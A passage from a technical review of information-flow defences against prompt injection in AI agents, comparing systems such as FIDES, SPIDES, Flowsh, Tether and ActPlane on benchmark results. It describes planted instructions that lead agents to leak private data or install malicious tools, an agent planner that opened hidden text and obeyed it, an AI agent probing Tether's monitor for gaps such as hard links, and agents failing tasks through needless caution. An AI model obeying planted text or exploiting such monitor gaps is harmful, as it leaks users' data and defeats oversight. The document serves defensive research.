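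With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. When FIDES hid results in variables but enforced no policy, 21 still succeeded, because its planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. A simpler defence, which has the model choose its tools at the start and disables the others, allowed 20. When FIDES also enforced its policies, no attack succeeded.

No attack succeeded against the basic planner either once it had labels and the same policies, so the policies explain why no attacks succeeded. FIDES's own contribution should therefore be judged by how much work the agent can still do under those policies.

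| GPT-4o, tasks completed without attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Basic planner, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

FIDES's task completion rate was eight percentage points higher than the basic planner's under the same policies. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, the lead grew to 16 points. But FIDES with GPT-4o still completed far fewer tasks than an agent with no protection, and both models have long been superseded.

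Some of the loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocks payments after the planner has read an untrusted file. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of the 97 tasks as depending on data in this way, most of them in the banking and Slack settings. Other failures were GPT-4o's own mistakes, such as mixing up variable names. The basic planner did better on travel because the policies allowed many of the travel tools even after it had read untrusted text, so hiding the text only made the job harder. With o1, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%.

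One banking task succeeded in an unexpected way. The user had asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner, so it judged by the visible amounts and changed the password because one amount was large. The policy allowed the change because the planner had never read the untrusted descriptions.

The test favoured FIDES because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels marked exactly where attacks could appear. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of those places. The tested version left out fixed-form answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

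### Fewer approvals with newer models

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels. An unprotected agent that completes 84% of its tasks does so without asking anyone, but a real product would ask the user before consequential actions. The paper therefore counts how many approvals each agent would need for the same level of security.

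Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner can see the labels and the policies. Before it opens a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which makes them count as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can read and endorse it once and let the agent do them all, rather than face as many as ten approval prompts.

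| GPT-5 on AgentDojo | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks on its own as the basic planner did with unlimited help. This gain depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Prudentia's planning also cost more, at almost five cents for a Slack task on GPT-4o, compared with about half a cent for the basic labelled planner, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost.

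The figures assume that users approve harmless requests and stop every attack, and the testers in Anthropic's study fell far short of that. Endorsement makes the assumption more important, because a user who overlooks a planted line among the ten jobs has authorised the agent to act on it without another prompt. But someone who gets seven prompts instead of fifty may well read them more carefully. Only a test with real users could establish which effect is larger.

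### Web pages with labels

A web page mixes text from many authors. On a shop's product page, the shop wrote the price, a customer wrote the review, and an advertiser supplied the banner. If a browser agent gives the whole page one trust label, it must either trust the review or distrust the price.

In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the website's operator labels each part of the page. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. On the shop's page, the planner sees the price but only a variable name in place of the review. SPIDES also hides the user's saved card number, because only the user and the shop may read it. If the planner opens the card number, SPIDES narrows the context label to those two readers.

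Browser tools create another difficulty, since one click may follow a link and another may delete an account. SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted sites. A click there might use the user's login, so SPIDES requires both the context and the input to be trusted. On any other site, a click can at worst send data, so SPIDES allows it if either the context and input are trusted or the site is a permitted reader. It asks the user about anything that fails these checks, and always blocks tools that run code in the page.

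To test this, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, that an attacker could choose the output of any model that received untrusted text, so the test measured only what the surrounding software would stop.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded, across five models |
|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | Labels, hidden text and checks on every action | 0% |
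| Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) | Hides untrusted text; the quarantined model returns short answers in the open | 4.6–6.8% |
| UCM with hidden answers | As above, but the planner can't see the answers | 0% |
| SOPGuard | Asks the user before data moves from one site to another | 53.2–73.2% |

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić et al., 2026) presents UCM, which relies on the fact that a page's structure can show which parts are untrusted without anyone reading them. UCM's remaining failures come from short answers, such as a number, that the planner reads and acts on. These failures are direct evidence that a restricted answer can still steer an agent, though only when an attacker fully controls the quarantined model. SPIDES avoids them because revealing an answer makes the context untrusted, so the next consequential action needs approval.

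SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so these figures are much more current than those for FIDES. SPIDES had the highest completion rate of any tested design on two of the five models. Part of its lead with Opus 5.5 had little to do with attacks, because the provider's safety filters blocked some responses when the model read passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept that material from the planner.

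SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, again from an imaginary user who always answers correctly. UCM never asks for approval, so some of SPIDES's advantage in completed tasks may come from the user's answers.

The 0% also depends on correct labels. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any part of a page as trusted and public if it has no label and inherits none from the section around it. If an operator forgets to label the reviews, every reviewer can instruct the agent. Distrusting unlabelled text would be safer, but would probably make SPIDES useless on most of today's websites. Labels also list only sites as readers, so SPIDES can't always distinguish a private message from a public comment on the same social network.

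### Estimating what influenced the agent

Most of what a model reads probably has no effect on its next action, so a system that could identify the text that mattered would block less. RTBAS, a 2025 system that Kolluri and colleagues describe, tries to identify that text in two ways. One uses attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its context as it writes. The other uses a language model to judge which parts mattered. The output then carries only the labels of the parts that seem to have influenced it.

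Both methods replace a cautious assumption with an estimate. If the estimate misses the text that steered the agent, the action gets a label that is too permissive. The judge is also a language model, so hostile text may mislead it.

Costa and colleagues mention a more careful method from Siddiqui and colleagues. It identifies the messages that influenced a reply, discards the others and has the model write the reply again from what is left. The new reply can't repeat anything from a discarded message, because the model no longer has it. But the discarded messages may still have affected the choice of what to keep.

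*Twin Agent* (2026) gives up formal guarantees for flexibility. One model explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second model, which acts. Limiting the length of the hints leaves little room for an attack, and the second model can still change its plan as it learns more. In tests that included AgentDojo and programming tasks with planted instructions, this design greatly reduced successful attacks and kept much of the original agent's usefulness. *Twin Agent* acknowledges that a stronger attack could defeat the design, because even a short hint may mislead the second model.

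Hiding text in variables also works less well when an agent saves its work. If the agent writes untrusted text to a file and opens the file later, the text may return as ordinary content. *DualView* is a defence for personal agents such as OpenClaw, which browse the web, run commands and write to the user's files. It keeps two versions of the user's environment. The agent works in one where symbols replace untrusted text, while people see the other, which contains the original text.

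## How can information be followed through shell commands and files?

FIDES and CaMeL can check a tool call before it runs because each tool's behavior is defined in advance. A shell command such as `npm test` has no fixed behavior, so the system has to monitor what the command does as it runs.

A system could avoid monitoring commands by assuming that each one has read both private and untrusted data. The first command's output would then restrict the context, and nearly everything afterwards would need approval. Checking a command's effects after an ordinary run doesn't work either, because the command may already have overwritten a file or sent data elsewhere.

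Two systems from November 2026, Flowsh and Tether, let the command run, record its inputs, and hold back its effects until they have checked them. Flowsh comes from Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA. Tether is the Google DeepMind system that allows the first upload of the status report and blocks the second.

### What Flowsh records

Flowsh runs each command in a new bubblewrap sandbox, where data can enter or leave only through files and a network proxy. Kim and colleagues track file access with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Their program records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. It identifies each file by its inode, an internal number, rather than its path, so a symbolic link can't disguise one file as another. The proxy records every site the command connects to.

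A large build can open files faster than Flowsh can process the records of those opens. Flowsh therefore pauses the command when the record buffer is three-quarters full and resumes it when the buffer is down to a quarter full. If a record is still lost, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label.

The command's label is the join of everything that may have influenced it:

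ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(variables) ⊔ ℓ(*f*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*f*ₘ) ⊔ ℓ(*s*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*s*ₙ)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the files the command opened and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the sites it contacted. The variables matter only when a planner passes hidden text to the command by name, as in the Dual LLM pattern. This applies the cautious assumption behind the context label to a program instead of a model.

In this example, an agent is comparing published papers with a confidential design document. One paper contains an instruction to install a malicious comparison tool, and the agent reads that paper before it opens the design document. The table uses the settings from Kim and colleagues' test, which trust package sites and treat all other sites as untrusted but public. It leaves out the system files that every program opens.

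| Command | Inputs besides the context | Command's label | What Flowsh does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the paper | A public website | Untrusted, public | Saves the paper in the project with this label |
| Extract the paper's text | The paper | Untrusted, public | Returns the text, which makes the context untrusted once the model reads it |
| Install the comparison tool | The package site | Untrusted, public | Asks the user, because the installation changes protected files outside the project |
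| Run the tool on the design document | The tool and the document | Untrusted, private | Blocks the request to the stranger's server |

The installation counts as untrusted because the context was already untrusted, even though the package site is trusted. If the user approves the installation by mistake, Flowsh still blocks the leak in the last row.

### Holding back files and requests

Flowsh treats files and requests differently because it can discard a file change but can't recall a request. File changes go to a separate layer, much as in YoloFS, and Flowsh checks them when the command ends. In the test, an untrusted command could change files in the project and the temporary folder, but not Git hooks, editor settings or shell start-up files.

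If every change passes, Flowsh applies them all. If any fails, the user has to accept or reject the whole set. Kim and colleagues give the example of a command that renames a file and updates a protected configuration file to match. Applying only the rename would leave the configuration pointing at a file that no longer exists.

The proxy checks each request before forwarding it. It first pauses the command and processes any outstanding records, so that the check includes any file opened just before the request. It then applies the weaker of the two policies from FIDES, which allows a request if the command's label is trusted or the site is a permitted reader. A blocked request fails with an error, but the command continues, and the agent can see in the result which site was blocked. The agent can then request approval and try again. The approval covers one destination during one command,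 so it can't become a standing rule the way "don't ask again" does.

Trusting package sites creates a risk that the test didn't cover. If the context is trusted as well, the weaker policy lets a newly installed package read private files and contact any server, so it wouldn't block a compromised release of a familiar package. Kim and colleagues point out that users can remove the exception for trusted contexts. Flowsh then enforces the permitted-readers rule on every request and probably asks for approval more often.

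### Labels that outlast the session

Flowsh stores each file's label in its extended attributes, small fields that Linux keeps alongside the contents, because files remain after a conversation ends and its context label disappears. A later command that opens the file inherits the label, even in a new conversation or after a restart. When a command changes an existing file, the file's new label is the join of its old label and the command's. Each folder has a separate label for the names of the files in it, because a name can carry data too. Flowsh discards any label that a command tries to write for itself.

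*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that marks whatever the agent's processes write and then marks any program that reads it, including programs the agent never started. In the paper's test, an unrelated program read a renamed file well after the agent had finished, and the monitor still linked that program to the agent. But the marks exist only in memory, so a restart erases them, and a severe memory shortage can too. The monitor also records events without blocking them.

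The user's other programs ignore stored labels. If the user pastes private figures into a public file with an ordinary editor, the file presumably keeps its public label, and the agent may later send it out. Kim and colleagues treat everything on the computer outside the agent as trusted, so the user is responsible for preventing such leaks. New files are less of a risk because, in the test, any file without a label got the most restrictive one.

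### Five policies on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-6.2 Sol 17 "knowledge tasks", such as answering questions from email, sorting bug reports and comparing a private project with published research. Eleven of these tasks involve untrusted material, and the researchers used them to build 19 attacks. The planted text is meant to overwrite a file that will later run code in 11 attacks, and to send private data to the attacker's server in the other 8. The model also did the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, which contain no attacks. The researchers ran every task three times under each policy.

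As in the SPIDES test, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once planted text had reached it.

Flowsh competed with four alternatives:

- **Lax sandbox:** permits everything.
- **Standard sandbox:** combines two Claude Code configurations. Commands can write to the project and the temporary folder, except for protected files, and can connect to a list of common development sites.
- **Strict sandbox:** permits no writing at all and connects only to package sites.
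- **Naive labels:** tracks labels in the agent but assumes that every command's output is untrusted and private.

In one set of runs, an ideal approver answered the approval prompts, rejecting every action that planted text had influenced and approving all others. The researchers added a prompt wherever a policy couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. For the lax and standard sandboxes, that meant a prompt before every shell command, even read-only ones.

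| Policy, with an ideal approver | Knowledge tasks completed | Prompts per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Prompts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh cut prompts by a factor of 5.8 on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. It beat the standard sandbox on knowledge tasks mostly because the fixed list of sites blocked safe connections that the work needed.

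The factors of 5.8 and 22.5 somewhat overstate the reduction in prompts that Flowsh would achieve compared with Codex or Claude Code's Manual mode, because neither product asks before every shell command. However, neither offers the guarantee that asking every time was meant to provide.

No attack succeeded under any of the five policies, but the tests assumed an approver who never makes a mistake, so this shows only that each policy either blocked the attack or asked about it. By contrast, Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Flowsh's prompts may be easier to judge, since they name the files or the destination at stake, and in 39 of 45 attack runs the first prompt was about the attack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether these prompts help real people decide.

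### The same tasks with nobody to ask

The researchers then removed the approver. Flowsh and the naive labels blocked whatever would have needed approval, while the sandboxes allowed everything within their limits.

| Policy, without approvals | Knowledge tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
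| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| Naive labels | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

Neither Flowsh nor naive labels let an attack through, but Flowsh completed far more work, especially on Terminal-Bench. This comparison is the best evidence for watching commands as they run.

Flowsh and the standard sandbox performed similarly overall. The standard sandbox completed more knowledge tasks and slightly more of Terminal-Bench, and all three of its failures came from a single attack on an editor settings file. But the choice of attacks favored the standard sandbox, because those that stole data sent it to the attacker's own server, which the sandbox's fixed list of allowed sites excludes. The list includes code-hosting sites where strangers can have accounts, and the test had no attack that sent data to one of those.

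Almost all of Flowsh's losses on knowledge tasks came from tasks that needed both untrusted and private material. It completed 6 of 27 of these runs, compared with 21 of 27 with the approver. In most of the failed runs, Flowsh had blocked a network request or a call to an outside tool. It completed all 24 runs in which the material was either all trusted or all public. Tracking labels therefore lets these other tasks run without a person, but it doesn't make tasks that involve the lethal trifecta safe to run unattended.

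Some failures had other causes. Even with the approver, the agent failed six knowledge runs because it was too cautious, for instance by not opening a link in a bug report labelled untrusted. Of the 86 Terminal-Bench runs that failed with the approver, 44 were on tasks that the agent also failed in all three attempts with the lax sandbox.

Flowsh is also slower, taking 412–982 milliseconds per shell call compared with 61–78 in the lax sandbox. Collecting records and looking up labels took most of the extra time. Completed tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens (the units of text that models process), partly because the agent needs instructions about labels. A user might not notice half a second beside the time the model takes to reply, but an agent that runs hundreds of short commands would slow down noticeably. Kim and colleagues think preparing each sandbox in advance could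 reduce the delay.

### How Tether turns system calls into actions

Flowsh gives one label to everything a command writes or prints, while Tether tries to work out which input went where. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the real files and records its system calls with strace, a standard Linux tracing tool. It then translates the record into a short list of abstract actions, each one of eleven kinds.

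The translation follows each process. If a process reads one file and then writes to another, Sistla and colleagues count the write as a copy. If it reads several files before writing, they count the write as combining them. If it reads files and then sends something over the network, Tether treats this as uploading each of those files. Other actions cover creating and deleting files, downloading, and gaining administrator rights.

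Each action updates the labels by a fixed rule. In this simplified list, *T* is the context label and σ(*f*) is the label of file *f*.

| Action | Context label afterwards | File labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Print file *f* where the model can read it | *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) | Unchanged |
| Copy *f* to *g* | Unchanged | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*), joined with any label on *g*'s location |
| Write text from the context to *g* | Unchanged | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*g*) ⊔ *T* |
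| Upload *f* | Unchanged | Unchanged, but the policy checks *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) first |

Copying the private inventory doesn't change the context label, so the agent can still post an unrelated public file afterwards. Every copy of the inventory keeps its label, including copies of copies. Like Flowsh, Tether holds each network request at a proxy until the policy has allowed everything the command has done so far, and applies the file changes only if the policy allows them.

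### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policies in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their test policy has 24 rules, and a refusal by any matching rule overrides permission from the others. With so many rules, an author can easily leave a gap, so they had a language model write proofs that the policy has seven properties, and Lean checked them. One property is that data from a secret file can reach only local machines:

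if σ₀(*f*) = Secret and *f* ⇝ *h*, then *h* ∈ Local

Here σ₀(*f*) is the file's label at the start, and *f* ⇝ *h* means that data from the file has flowed to machine *h*. Another property is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. These properties hold for every sequence of permitted actions, however long, so they would also rule out a leak spread over fifty harmless-looking steps.

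The proofs cover abstract actions, but a real command makes system calls, which have to be translated into those actions. Nobody has proved that the translation covers all of the many ways Linux can move data between files. If it misses one, a private file can end up with a public label, and the policy will allow an upload that it should have blocked, even though it applies its rules correctly.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out by randomly chosen methods and comparing Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version, which had gaps such as failing to account for hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, it never succeeded. This is encouraging, but ten tasks can't establish that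 no gaps remain.

### The 344 attacks Tether blocked

The researchers measured Tether on longer jobs by replaying recorded agent runs from two sets of paired benign and adversarial coding tasks. They also ran auto mode on the same recordings, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer model, first with its normal instructions and then with Tether's policy added to them.

| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
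|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Giving the reviewer the policy in words reduced its false alarms but made it miss more attacks, because it applied the list of permitted sites inconsistently. With either set of instructions, it missed attacks inside scripts whose behaviour wasn't visible from the command. These false alarm rates are per run, so they aren't comparable with the 0.4% per action that Anthropic reported.

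All 344 attacks were ones that Tether could model. The researchers left out runs that they couldn't replay from start to finish, including some that needed services they couldn't imitate. They also left out runs that used background processes or databases, and runs in which the agent made a permitted change with harmful content, such as adding bad code to a file it was supposed to edit.

Of the replayable runs outside Tether's scope, 28.2% in the first set and 22.1% in the second required judging content, which no monitor of this kind can do. Tether could have intercepted a further 36.3% and 71.5% by banning background processes and databases, including harmless ones. The comparison with auto mode therefore covers only the attacks that suit Tether. A reviewer model can read code and assess whether it makes sense for the task, but these figures don't measure how well it does that.

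The researchers also refined the policy on recordings from the same benchmarks until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so they didn't test it on entirely new material. They used each task's description to decide which files were sensitive and which sites were permitted. A company would have to make these choices for its own projects.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, often during a package installation. Sistla and colleagues think these refusals were right and could become prompts to the user. Even so, a 4.7% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in daily use. If one run in a thousand contained an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack it caught.

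### Rules that the agent writes

The labels in Flowsh and Tether come from someone who knows which files and sites matter. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, look for that knowledge in the instruction files that projects already write for agents. Of the 2,116 statements they examined from 64 projects, 1,361 were rules, such as "run tests before committing", and the operating system could enforce 607 of those rules. Most of the rules don't specify the exact command or folder, so ActPlane has an agent read the project and translate each rule into a precise form. An eBPF program then enforces it in the kernel, even inside a script.

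ActPlane limits the risk of letting an agent write its own rules by allowing it to add restrictions but never remove those loaded before it started. A misled agent can write useless rules for itself, but it must still follow the user's.

ActPlane's labels spread between processes, files and connections much as Flowsh's do. Reading or writing never removes a label, so long sessions collect too many. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process to clear them, which is safe only if the new process receives no private data.

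In a test of 38 of the rules on 190 short recorded sessions, 114 of which contained a violation, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three controls that check only tool calls, including one based on FIDES, detected 34–40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts. ActPlane missed violations largely because the agent had translated some rules too narrowly. After the agent saw the missed violations and revised those rules, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same sessions rather than new ones.

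When ActPlane told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, 86 of the 114 violations ended with the agent following the rule, compared with 27 when ActPlane refused without explanation.

A second test used 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something harmful. Without ActPlane, 106 had harmful outcomes, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those (74%). It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. It missed harmful messages and file contents, as well as uploads and database changes that happened inside another service. Its overhead was 1.9–8.4%, well below Flowsh's, although the workloads differed and ActPlane doesn't keep changes in a separate layer for approval. One of its responses is to end the offending process after the operation has happened, which is too late if the operation sent data.

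*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, another kernel monitor, which is designed to work without written rules for each task. A language model lists the files and sites named in the user's request, and Argus treats those as permitted. A second model judges unclear cases, which brings back the uncertainty of an AI reviewer. Once a command's output has brought sensitive data into the conversation, Argus marks the agent and all its later commands for the rest of the session. They can then send data only to sites the user named, unless the second model allows an exception. Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average across four models.

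### Where the labels lose precision

These monitors can all record that a program opened a file, but not what it did with the contents. A search through every file in a project opens the secret ones too, even if it finds nothing there, and such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Flowsh is even less precise because it counts opening a file as reading all of it and ignores the order of events within a command. If a command writes a report and then opens a secret file, Flowsh still labels the report private. The agent could avoid this by running the two steps as separate commands. Tracking data inside each program would be more accurate, but it needs separate work for each programming language and usually slows the program down.

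Labels for websites are just as coarse. Flowsh gives everything from github.com one label, so a colleague's code and a stranger's bug report count as equally trustworthy. It also treats a company's private repository and a public page as the same destination when data is sent. In the test, a separate tool fetched bug reports and labeled each response individually, which partly avoided this problem. Kim and colleagues suggest that the proxy could also consider the credential attached to a request, since a request made with a company's token is likely to return private data. Checking the credential would have helped in the Cowork leak, where the address was correct but the account belonged to a stranger.

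Background processes are difficult because they outlive the command that started them. A developer often wants an agent to start a web server and then test it with further commands. Flowsh ends every process when the command finishes, so no process can act unobserved later. However, 21 of its failed Terminal-Bench runs needed a process that kept running. Tether can pause a background process until the policy has been evaluated, but its tracing stops when the original command ends, so a cautious policy has to forbid such processes. Sistla and colleagues propose tracing the whole container with eBPF instead.

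A database mixes data with different labels behind a single connection. When an agent sends a query, a separate server program reads the records, so monitoring the agent's command doesn't reveal which ones were read. Giving the whole database one label would make a public price list private because customer records are stored in the same database. Sistla and colleagues suggest also translating queries into abstract actions, so that individual parts of a table could have their own labels.
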